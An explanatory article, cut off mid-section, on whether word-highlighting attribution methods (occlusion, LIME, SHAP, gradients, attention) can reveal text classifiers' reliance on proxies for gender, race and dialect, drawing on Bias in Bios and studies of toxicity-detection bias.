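# Highlighted words as explanations for text classifiers when the words are proxies for protected attributes

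## What is a highlighted word supposed to tell the reader?

A text classifier is a computer model that assigns a text to one of several categories. Examples include spam filters, systems that mark online comments as toxic, and recruiting tools that guess a person's occupation from a few lines of prose. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's millions of parameters why it put a particular text in a particular category. Researchers have therefore developed methods that highlight the words that influenced the prediction. One use of these highlights is to check whether a classifier disadvantages people because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender, race or religion on which decisions should not, or legally may not, depend.

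In this invented example, a classifier has to predict a person's occupation from a biography: "She trained in Leeds and has twenty years of experience in surgery. Her work centres on women's health." The person is a surgeon, but the classifier predicts "nurse". In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) gave classifiers this task with nearly 400,000 real biographies from the web, after removing the opening sentence that named the occupation.

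The software first splits the biography into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A feature attribution method then scores each token's contribution to one prediction, here "surgeon". A positive score means that the token pushed the classifier towards "surgeon", and a negative score means that it pushed the classifier away. The highlight shows these scores as colours, for example green for positive and red for negative, with stronger colours for scores further from zero. In the example, "surgery" is bright green at +0.5, "she" is red at −0.3, and "her" and "health" are faintly red at −0.1. The biography is invented, but the scores come from *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis, 2023), which reports them for female surgeons. The paper's classifier was trained on a collection deliberately constructed so that every surgeon was a man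 and every nurse a woman.

"She" and "her" are explicit indicators because they state the protected attribute. "Women's" is a proxy word. It does not state the gender of the person described, since many men work on women's health, but it is statistically associated with that gender, and a classifier can use it to much the same effect. Developers who want to keep gender out of a decision can delete the explicit indicators before training or prediction, a step known as scrubbing, but this leaves the proxy words in the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues, for example, deleted first names and eleven pronouns and titles.

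It is harder to tell whether "health" is a proxy for gender. The word has the same score as "her", so the two are highlighted identically. In Brandl and colleagues' results, though, "health" also counted against male surgeons, and it still counted against surgeons of both genders after the researchers neutralised pronouns, titles and names. The word probably separates surgeons from nurses more than it separates men from women, but a reader can't tell that from a single highlighted biography.

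### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the highlight had coloured only "surgery". Most readers would find that sensible, but it would be false if the pronouns had pushed the classifier away from "surgeon". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computed, from plausibility, the degree to which it convinces people. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

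When someone is looking for discrimination, a highlight's faithfulness to the classifier conflicts with its plausibility to the reader. A highlighted "she" is an absurd reason for deciding that somebody is not a surgeon, and its absurdity is evidence of discrimination. A method tuned to produce highlights that people like would tend to remove that highlight.

People also can't judge faithfulness by eye. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that colours random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking displays and make better decisions, even though they would learn nothing from the colours about how the model works.

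Researchers can treat a highlight as a claim about the model and test it, for instance by deleting the highest-scoring words to see whether the prediction changes. Such tests assume that each part of a text contributes independently of the others, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg describe without endorsing. They expect no method to pass every test, because any explanation simplifies, and they ask for measures of how faithful a method is on a given task or kind of input. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results, so validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

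### Direct and indirect bias

Bias is direct when a classifier relies on the protected attribute itself, as when the probability of "surgeon" drops because the text contains "she", and indirect when it relies on a proxy, such as "women's". Scrubbing words like "she" from the text removes the obvious source of direct bias, but the classifier can still rely on proxies.

American employment law makes a related distinction between disparate treatment, which is treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact, which is when a policy neutral on its face falls disproportionately on a protected group. *EEOC Issues Directive to Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, traces the disparate-impact doctrine to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power. The doctrine's standing is now in dispute.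 In June 2026 the Justice Department told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these rules, that the commission's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims.

Disparate treatment and disparate impact do not correspond exactly to direct and indirect bias. Disparate impact concerns outcomes, whichever words produced them, while direct and indirect bias are two routes inside the model. *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2022) connects the law to a distinction between procedural fairness, which concerns how a decision was made, and outcome fairness, which concerns who received what. Highlights concern procedure, so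 they bear fairly naturally on disparate treatment, but on disparate impact only through further argument.

### Three measures of unfairness

Outcome fairness has numerical measures, and none of them needs a highlight.

The true positive rate is the share of true cases that a classifier recognises, and the gap is the difference between two groups. With $Y$ for the true occupation, $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted one and $G$ for gender, the gap for women in occupation $y$ is

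$$P[\hat{Y}=y \mid G=\text{female}, Y=y] - P[\hat{Y}=y \mid G=\text{male}, Y=y].$$

The simplest classifier that De-Arteaga and colleagues trained, with pronouns and names left in the text, recognised 54.5% of female surgeons and 71% of male surgeons, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified. A recruiter who relied on it would therefore start with a pool that had a smaller share of women than the data.

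Demographic parity requires a classifier to give each group the favourable decision at the same rate, regardless of who really is a surgeon. People often express it as a ratio of the groups' rates. If a classifier labels 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women "surgeon", the ratio is 18/30, or 0.6, where 1 would be parity.

Individual unfairness starts from a single text. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, replace the words that mark one group with those of each other group in turn and measure how far the prediction moves:

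$$IU(x) = \left| f_{\hat{y}}(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f_{\hat{y}}\big(x^{(g')}\big) \right|$$

Here $G$ is the set of groups, $|G|$ is the number of groups, $g$ is the group in the original text, $f_{\hat{y}}$ is the probability of the category that the classifier originally chose, and $x^{(g')}$ is the text rewritten for group $g'$. If the classifier gives the example biography a probability of 0.60 for "nurse", and 0.35 once "he" and "his" replace "she" and "her", the biography's individual unfairness is 0.25.

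The result of a swap test depends on which words are swapped. Swapping pronouns leaves "women's health" unchanged, so a classifier that ignores pronouns and relies on proxies could give the same answer for every biography and still miss far more women than men. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a swap of this kind, and their simplest classifier changed its answer for 5.5% of the biographies. They warn against treating this figure as the effect of changing the person's gender, because everything else that correlates with gender would then have to change too.

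A classifier can also become fairer by one measure and less fair by another, so calling it "fair" means little without naming the measure. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model, to detect toxic comments, they added copies of the training comments with the group words swapped. For race, average individual unfairness fell from 3.17 to 0.50, but the disparity between groups in the share of toxic comments that the model missed rose from 10.04 to 18.45.

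### Why people expected highlights to help

Balkır and colleagues spell out the simple argument behind this expectation. Models learn faulty reasoning from biased data and so make biased predictions, which means that anyone who can see the reasoning can catch the bias. It seems, then, that a reader only needs to check whether a word like "she" is highlighted.

Highlighted words can expose a classifier's bias when the bias is crude enough. Brandl and colleagues trained a classifier on lopsided data, and it scored 0 for male nurses and 14.8 for female surgeons on a scale where 100 is perfect. The highest-scoring words in its explanations included "she", "he" and "mrs", so anyone inspecting them would have known that the classifier was relying on gender.

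Cases like this led to a much broader hope for explainable AI, the general name for methods that make a model's behaviour understandable. *Beyond XAI* (2023) cites a survey in which 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also discuss fairness. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) says it is clear from the literature that explainability strongly supports fairness. A Forbes article went further, saying that lenders and insurers were already using explainable AI to make sure their loan rates and premiums were fair. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) quote the article in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, but they knew of no reliable evidence that existing methods could do this.

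### What two reviews found

Balkır and colleagues searched the main archive of language-processing conference papers for work that cited the common explanation methods and mentioned fairness or bias. Many papers gave fairness as a motivation, but only a handful used an explanation method to look for bias. All of these used feature attribution, and all but one used it only to illustrate a point on a few examples. One study of political bias explained two texts. After adding relevant work from outside the search, the reviewers tabulated seven studies, nearly all on hate speech or abusive language. Three years later, Wang and colleagues still described the research as mostly qualitative or confined to limited set-ups.

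The example illustrates some of Balkır and colleagues' reasons. Its highlight explains one prediction about one person. Somebody had to choose that biography, presumably because they already suspected a problem with gender, so the method is poor at finding biases that nobody has thought of. After finding a red "she", they would still not know how many biographies the word affects. They also have to recognise that a highlighted word is suspicious. A hate-speech classifier may penalise Black speakers by flagging slurs that the group has reclaimed, and a reader who does not know that usage may see a highlighted slur as a good reason for the prediction. Some biases don't depend on individual words, and developers can manipulate explanations to hide a model's reliance on protected attributes.

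Their deepest objection is to the kind of fairness that explanations can help achieve. In practice, people use explanations to check whether a model relies on words such as gendered pronouns, which at best leads to a model that ignores those words. This is "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a decision is fair if the decision-maker does not look at the protected attribute, and critics had rejected it long before.

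*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) identifies seven typical claims about explanations and fairness in 175 articles. The vaguest is that explanations help to achieve fairness, without specifying which kind or for whom. Three concern fairness as a formal measure: explanations let people report on it, trace unfairness to its sources, and reduce that unfairness. The other three concern the people involved. Explanations are supposed to help them judge fairness better, make them see the system as fairer, and let them adjust it to their own idea of what is fair.

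They found the literature highly optimistic and much of that optimism misplaced. Many claims were vague, and many treated reliance on a sensitive feature as unfair without giving a reason. Others required something the methods cannot provide. They also objected to the claim that explanations make people see a system as fairer, because this is no benefit if the system is unfair. The better aim, they argued, is for people to see a system as fair only when it is.

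Deck and colleagues argue that low scores on sensitive features are neither sufficient nor necessary for demographic parity, though some researchers had taken them as a guarantee of it. "She" may score zero while the classifier gets the same information from "women's". Even a classifier that used no gendered information would label a larger share of men than women "surgeon" if a larger share of the men were surgeons. A developer who wanted equal rates despite that difference might have to let the model use gender, and "she" would then be highlighted even though the classifier satisfied parity.

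This leaves two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the highlight is faithful to the model, meaning that "she" did make the model less likely to predict "surgeon" and that words with little or no highlighting had little effect. The second is what a reader may infer from the highlight about the treatment of this surgeon or of female surgeons in general. Answering the first question well does not settle the second. When Wang and colleagues compared attribution methods on hate speech, a method's faithfulness did not determine how well its scores identified biased predictions.

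## How do ordinary words come to stand in for gender, race or religion?

A classifier that is never given anyone's gender can still treat women differently if the men and women in its training texts hold different jobs and write somewhat different things about themselves.

To train a classifier, a developer supplies texts labeled with the correct answers. The classifier predicts an answer for each text, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to bring later predictions closer to the labels. These numbers are easiest to picture in a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order and, for each occupation, adds up the weights of the words in the text. A word gets a positive weight for "nurse" if it helps separate nurses from everyone else, even if it has nothing to do with nursing.

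In the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected, women make up 90.8% of the nurses and 14.8% of the surgeons, by the count that Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) give for their training data in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*. Now suppose that "husband" appears in 10% of women's biographies and 2% of men's, whatever their occupation. (These two figures are invented.) Then

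$$P(\text{husband} \mid \text{nurse}) = 0.908 \times 0.10 + 0.092 \times 0.02 \approx 0.093$$

$$P(\text{husband} \mid \text{surgeon}) = 0.148 \times 0.10 + 0.852 \times 0.02 \approx 0.032$$

The word "husband" is almost three times as common among nurses, so a classifier choosing between the two occupations makes fewer mistakes if it counts the word towards "nurse". The word helps only because it is linked to gender, since among women alone, or among men alone, it carries no information about occupation.

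The same arithmetic shows why scrubbing "she" from a text can make a proxy like "husband" stronger. The classifier can get the gender from "she" when it is present, so "husband" adds nothing, but after scrubbing, "husband" is one of the better clues left.

If women were half of the nurses and half of the surgeons, "husband" would appear in 6% of both groups' biographies and would not help a classifier tell them apart. Han and colleagues tested this on the real biographies by resampling the training data in steps, from the original skew to perfect balance and then to a reversed skew. An ordinary classifier became fairer as the data approached balance, then much less fair as the skew reversed. But when they trained a classifier to guess the mood of tweets, perfectly balanced data gave a less fair result than slightly skewed data.

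In real text, a word may be more than a proxy for gender, unlike "husband" in this example. The word "women's", like "health", may also help separate nurses from surgeons of the same gender. If so, it would keep some of its weight even in balanced data.

### *Bias in Bios*

The standard test case is a set of online biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with two capitalised words followed by "is a" or "is an" and an occupation. After removing duplicates, they had 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. The median biography is 72 tokens long. Because people usually write such texts in the third person, the pronouns indicate each person's gender, although this method recognises only two genders.

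They trained three kinds of classifier, each once on the full text and once on scrubbed text. The first was the bag of words. The second replaced each word with its embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways, and averaged the embeddings over the biography. The third was a recurrent neural network, which reads the embeddings in order, forwards and backwards.

With the full text, all three tended to miss whichever gender was rarer in an occupation. The correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the true positive rate gap for women was between 0.82 and 0.86. The bag-of-words classifier's gap of 16.5 percentage points among surgeons is one instance. Its effect on a recruiter's pool follows from Bayes' theorem. If $\pi$ is the share of women among surgeons, and $T_f$ and $T_m$ are the true positive rates for women and men, the share of women among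 the surgeons that the classifier recognises is

$$\frac{\pi T_f}{\pi T_f + (1-\pi) T_m} = \frac{0.146 \times 0.545}{0.146 \times 0.545 + 0.854 \times 0.71} \approx 0.116.$$

Whenever the rarer gender also has the lower true positive rate, its share must be smaller among the people recognised than among the candidates. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds in which the people recognised in one round became the candidates for the next, and the imbalance grew over time.

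The researchers tested the classifiers by swapping the gender indicators in the biographies. This changed the embedding classifier's prediction for 12.2% of the biographies and the recurrent network's for 4.6%. The bag-of-words classifier labeled some female rappers as models until their biographies used male pronouns, and some male paralegals as attorneys until theirs used female pronouns.

Scrubbing shrank the gaps and left overall accuracy roughly the same. But some occupations kept large gaps, and the correlation between the gaps and occupational imbalance only fell to between 0.71 and 0.74.

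To measure how much information about gender remained in the scrubbed text, the researchers trained new classifiers to predict gender from it. They sampled 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of the 21 occupations with enough people of both genders, so that occupation alone could not predict gender. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

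De-Arteaga and colleagues compare scrubbing to the curtain that hides candidates at orchestra auditions. The jury can still hear the candidates' shoes, so orchestras also put down a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off. Text has no obvious equivalent of the carpet, because so many words correlate with gender, most of them weakly, that the researchers thought it infeasible to delete them all. Others have since tried deleting the words that attribution methods pick out.

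They do not establish why the difference exists. Men and women in the same occupation may describe themselves differently, or they may specialise in different things. If they specialise in different things, it is harder to call the remaining words illegitimate, since a surgeon's specialty is part of the job.

### Looking for the proxies

De-Arteaga and colleagues used the recurrent network's attention weights to look for individual proxy words. For each token $t$, the network computes a vector $h_t$ and a positive attention weight $\alpha_t$. The weights add up to 1, and the network bases its prediction on the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. The researchers read a large weight as a sign that the token is highly predictive.

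They first took the network that predicted gender from scrubbed biographies and added up the attention that each word received. "Women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" consistently received the most. These were only candidates, because a word can reveal gender without affecting the predicted occupation. So they compared the attention that the occupation classifiers gave each candidate with and without explicit gender indicators in the text. Without the indicators, "women" received more attention in every occupation. "Wife" and "husband" also received more, but the increase was smaller. The researchers concluded that the classifier was probably using these words as proxies.

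That conclusion holds only if attention is a sound explanation of what the network does, and the formula gives some reasons to doubt this. Attention weights have no sign, so a large one can't show whether "women" counted for or against "surgeon". The network reads in both directions, so the vector $h_t$ also contains information from neighbouring words, and attention on "women" may partly reflect the "health" that follows. The weights must also add up to 1, so deleting pronouns that used to receive attention leaves more for every other word, even if the network treats those words exactly as before. Deleting "women" and checking whether the predictions changed would have been a more direct test.

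De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that a network trained on scrubbed biographies gave the word "she" far more attention at prediction time than a network trained on unscrubbed ones. They attribute this to the embeddings, which place "she" near words that the network had already learned to use. A developer who scrubs the training data therefore has to scrub the incoming texts as well.

The collection has been in use ever since, including in a user study by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl on how people respond to highlights.

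### Differences among women

A classifier can have no true positive rate gap between women and men and still favour some women over others because of how they write, since the gap compares only group averages. *Social Norm Bias*, by Cheng, Mackey and colleagues (2021), measured this effect on the biographies from *Bias in Bios*.

They first trained a model to judge from scrubbed text whether a biography had originally used "she" or "he", weighting the data so that both genders counted equally within each occupation. The model was right 68% of the time. Its score for a text indicates how closely the text resembles the women's biographies in the collection. The scores also reflect wider ideas about gender, since the importance of individual words in the model correlated at 0.68 with students' ratings of how masculine or feminine those words seemed.

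Next, they looked only at women within one occupation and tested whether the occupation classifier gave higher probabilities to those whose texts resembled men's. Finally, they measured how this preference correlated with the share of men across all 28 occupations. A correlation of 0 would mean no pattern, while 1 would mean that the more male an occupation is, the more the classifier favors women in it whose texts resemble men's.

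A common way to remove a gap between the genders is to set a different cut-off for each. Suppose a classifier gives three female surgeons probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. If the women's cut-off is lowered from 0.6 to 0.4, the second also passes, and the gap may disappear. But their order stays the same, so if the third came last because she mentions her husband and a women's college, she is still last. In Cheng and Mackey's results, this method reduced the gap to exactly 0 but left the correlation unchanged, at 0.80 for the bag of words and 0.85 for embeddings.

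Adversarial training, which penalises the classifier whenever a second model can recover gender from its predictions, did better on this measure, reducing the correlations to 0.41 and 0.55. But it also left the largest gaps of any method tested on those two kinds of classifier, so a developer who chose a method by the gap alone would have rejected it.

Some masculine-sounding words are good evidence of a person's occupation. "Computer" leans slightly masculine in these biographies, but a classifier can reasonably use it to recognise software engineers. Cheng and Mackey therefore repeated the measurement after removing from the gender model every word that was distinctive of the occupation among both women and men. With separate cut-offs, the correlation fell to 0.52 for the bag of words and 0.60 for embeddings, so gendered writing still mattered. For BERT it fell from 0.46 to about zero.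 The evidence against BERT is therefore much weaker, since its apparent preference may have come from occupational vocabulary.

### Identity terms in toxicity detection

Classifiers that detect toxic comments learned their associations in a similar way, from words that name a group outright. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a model trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages that gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

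The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the test data were toxic. If the same share held in training, more than half of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a model that treated the word itself as an insult would have been right more often than not. "Queer", "homosexual" and "muslim" were also over-represented in toxic comments, while "atheist" and "feminist" were not. The network could in principle have learned to tell an insult from a self-description, but the training data contained too few harmless examples to make that necessary.

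Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the over-represented terms harmlessly to the training data. They tested the resulting model on 77,000 artificial sentences made by putting different identity terms into the same templates. On these sentences, the model's score for ranking toxic sentences above harmless ones rose from 0.952 to 0.960, where 1 is perfect. Its score on ordinary comments barely changed. Adding the same number of random passages did not help.

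"Gay" is an explicit indicator because it names a group, but the author may not belong to that group. A gay man describing himself and a stranger discussing gay marriage both use the word. A classifier that penalizes the word harms anyone who wants to discuss the subject, especially the people with the most reason to discuss it.

### Dialect

Dialect, by contrast, can indicate the author's race. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two large collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. It estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, a dialect that many but not all African Americans use. In one collection, this likelihood correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42. A classifier trained on that collection wrongly labelled as offensive 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets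 in the dialect, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. In a separate set of tweets from people who had stated their race, the classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label African American authors' tweets offensive.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on five datasets.

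Dixon and colleagues traced the problem to a lopsided sample whose labels were broadly right, but with dialect, many of the labels are doubtful. Sap and colleagues showed this by asking crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets again, with some workers seeing a note about the tweet's likely dialect or the author's likely race. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating for whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone was 0.55 without a note and 0.44 with either kind. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, if ignorance of the dialect shaped the original labels, collecting more tweets and labelling them the same way would only reinforce the classifier's mistake.

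Highlights can also miss markers of dialect. Some markers are words that a method can colour, but others are grammatical. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, contrasts "She is at the library studying" with "She at the library studying". The second sentence differs only in leaving out "is", and a method can't highlight a word that isn't there.

### Does the problem persist?

Developers have known about these biases for years, and commercial services still have them. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five moderation services between March and August 2024, including those of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. When they swapped the name of a dominant group for that of a marginalised one in otherwise identical sentences, the score for hate speech usually rose. LGBTQIA+ terms raised it in every service, and Amazon's service penalised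 terms for Muslims and Jews especially heavily in harmless sentences. Terms for Latinx people were an exception and mostly drew lower scores than "white" did.

Hartmann and colleagues also used SHAP, a feature attribution method, to find the words that caused harmless sentences to be flagged. Alongside "gay" and "jews" they found "israeli", "chinese" and "mohammed", which they describe as merely correlated with the identities. Such words may explain why swapping identity terms barely affected the scores from Google's service, even though it wrongly flagged a great deal of harmless text about Muslims. They suspect that the errors came from related words such as "Islam", which remain in the text after a swap.

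The data has not improved much either. In HateXplain, one of the datasets the researchers used for testing, annotators had labelled 85% of the sentences containing the researchers' neutral identity terms as hate speech. A classifier trained on such data could learn to associate those terms with abuse, like the one from 2017.

More capable models still have this difficulty. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages, including two current guard models, which are language models built to screen text for harm. To pass, a system had to rank harmful sentences above similar-looking harmless ones about as well as a single native speaker could tell them apart. The systems failed in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The researchers argue that the systems decide by vocabulary and surface form instead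 of by what a message does.

The evidence for dialect is more mixed. Ghimire found that toxic-bert, an older but widely used open model, gave tweets in African American English an average toxicity score of 0.28, against 0.15 for standard American English. He assumed that all the tweets were harmless, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in toxicity. *Not Safe for All* (2026) examines the safety filters that decide whether a written request to an image generator is acceptable. One filter, PromptGuard, censored 43.6% of harmless requests in African American English, 23.4 percentage points more than its baseline. Another, SLD, censored 0.6%, so a penalty for dialect is not inevitable.

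When Sap and colleagues tested Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Jigsaw, it gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, it handled neutral mentions of identity better than the other four services, but dialect still accounted for about 5% of the false alarms they classified by hand. The service will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

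## How are word scores computed, and how can a proxy's influence drop out of them?

A classifier may learn to treat "husband" or "women's" in a biography as evidence that the person is not a surgeon. An attribution method summarizes the classifier's computation on each biography as one score per word. The main methods measure different things, but with any of them a proxy can help decide the outcome and still score near zero.

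In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the classifier's log-odds for "surgeon" given the text $x$. Log-odds are the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability. They are 0 when $p$ is 0.5, positive above that and negative below. They are convenient because each word in a simple bag-of-words classifier adds its weight to them.

### Methods that delete words

Occlusion deletes one word, runs the classifier again and records the difference:

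$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

If removing "women's" raises the log-odds from −0.1 to +0.1, the word's score is −0.2. Li and colleagues applied the idea to language in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), erasing words, phrases and even single units inside the network. They looked at cases where erasing something improved a prediction to find what the model was wrongly relying on. If the classifier mistakes a surgeon for a nurse, erasing "women's" would be such a case.

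Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which deletes many random sets of words and fits a simple additive model to the results. It chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(f(x_z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if the shortened text $x_z$ keeps word $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to texts that resemble the original. The score of word $i$ is $w_i$. LIME usually also limits how many words can have a nonzero score, to keep the explanation short. Because the deletions are random, a second run can produce different scores, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in the procedure.

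SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The words are the players and the classifier's output is the payoff. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the output changes when word $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

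$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ words, and $v(S)$ is the classifier's expected output when it has only the words in $S$. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for no words at all. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists the three axioms that single out this scoring rule. Words that always contribute the same amount get the same score, a word that never contributes gets zero, and the scores for the sum of two functions $v$ are the sums of the scores for each. A typical biography of 72 tokens has $2^{72}$ subsets, so in practice the software samples them.

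### Gradients and attention

For each number in a token's embedding $e_i$, the gradient $\nabla_{e_i} f$ gives the slope of the output, and one backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all tokens. The plain gradient method takes some summary of these slopes as the score. Input-times-gradient multiplies each number by its slope and adds up the products:

$$s_i = e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f(e)$$

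This score is a linear estimate of how much the output would change if the embedding were set to zero, as Shrikumar and colleagues note in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016). It therefore approximates a kind of occlusion with little computation, but it fails where the network's response is far from linear.

Integrated gradients, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the slopes along a straight path from a neutral baseline $e'$ to the actual text:

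$$IG_i = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} f\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)\,d\alpha$$

For text, they suggest embeddings of zero as the baseline. The scores satisfy completeness, which means that they add up to $f(e) - f(e')$.

In a bag-of-words classifier, all the methods described so far score a word by its own weight if the baseline is an empty text and LIME has no limit on the number of words. Their scores differ when words interact.

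Attention weights are different because the network computes them for its own use. In the recurrent classifiers that most of the research examined, the network gives the vector $h_i$ at each position a weight $\alpha_i$ in its prediction, computed as

$$a_i = v^{\top}\tanh(W h_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp a_i}{\sum_k \exp a_k}$$

where training sets $v$ and $W$. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) gives this formula with an additional term for tasks that have a query, such as answering a question.

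### Many weak proxies

A proxy's influence can disappear from view even when every score is exactly right. Suppose a bag-of-words classifier assigns these log-odds for "surgeon" to the words of a woman's biography (the numbers are invented):

| Words | Log-odds for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "surgery" | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| "hospital" | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| "residency" | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| ten faintly gendered words | −0.2 | −2.0 |
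| all thirteen | | −0.1 |

The total of −0.1 corresponds to a probability of 0.475, so the classifier narrowly predicts that she is not a surgeon. Without the ten gendered words, the total would be +1.9 and the probability 0.87. Those words reversed the prediction, yet the three strongest highlights are all on task words, and each gendered word is highlighted only a sixth as strongly as "surgery". A reader would probably conclude that the prediction was based on slightly weak evidence of medical training.

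A common faithfulness test would not reveal the problem either. Deleting the three words with the largest scores lowers the probability from 0.475 to 0.12, and no other three deletions would change it as much. The highlight passes because it ranks the words correctly. LIME's limit on the number of words could remove all ten proxies from the explanation.

Because the scores are additive, a reader could recover the −2.0 by summing the ten scores, but only if they knew which ten words belong together. A word that appears only slightly more often in women's biographies, as many do in *Bias in Bios*, doesn't look gendered.

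### Redundant cues

Suppose a classifier lowers the log-odds by 1 if a biography contains "husband", "mother" or both. If a woman's biography contains both, deleting either word alone changes nothing because the other is still there, so occlusion gives each a score of 0. Neither word is highlighted, even though these references to her family lowered the log-odds by 1.

The Shapley value does better here. Whichever of the two words is added first lowers the output by 1, and the other doesn't change it. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a score of −½.

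*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes the same problem in a small network whose output stops rising once the sum of two inputs exceeds a threshold. Beyond that point, setting either input to zero doesn't change the output, and the gradient is zero, so occlusion and input-times-gradient both give each input a score of zero. Integrated gradients gives each input one half, because its path begins where the output still responds to the inputs. LIME also gives each word one half if it weights all four versions of the text equally, but its scores approach zero as it puts less weight on the version with both words removed.

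A Shapley value of −½ for each word is still ambiguous. The values would be the same if the classifier penalized only the combination of "husband" and "mother", and neither word alone. Deleting "husband" would then remove the entire penalty, whereas in the original example it would change nothing. A developer deciding which words to scrub needs to know which of these classifiers they have, but the Shapley highlights are identical for both. Occlusion distinguishes them, since it gives each word −1 when the penalty requires both words and 0 in the original example.

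Dividing the credit also produces weak highlights. If a text contains ten proxies and any one of them is enough to trigger the penalty, each is credited with a tenth of the penalty.

When a network responds to the smaller of two signals, integrated gradients assigns the whole effect to the smaller signal, although both matter. Shrikumar and colleagues found the same flaw in a simple version of their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit in the network with its state on a reference input. They added a rule to correct the flaw.

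If "husband" and "mother" carry the same information during training, a classifier can also reach the same accuracy by relying on either, and chance may decide which. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking of them can be faithful to the individual model, stable under retraining and complete. Two interchangeable features are equally likely to rank in either order after each training run. The theorem is about overall rankings of features, and most of the tests used tabular data such as credit records. Of 77 public datasets of this kind, 68% showed unstable rankings. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. An auditor with access to only one trained classifier can't do that, and may see "husband" highlighted when the next version would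 have highlighted "mother".

### From a list of numbers to one colour

Gradient methods produce a number for every dimension of a token's embedding, often several hundred, which the software must combine into one score to highlight the token. How it combines them can determine whether a proxy is highlighted at all.

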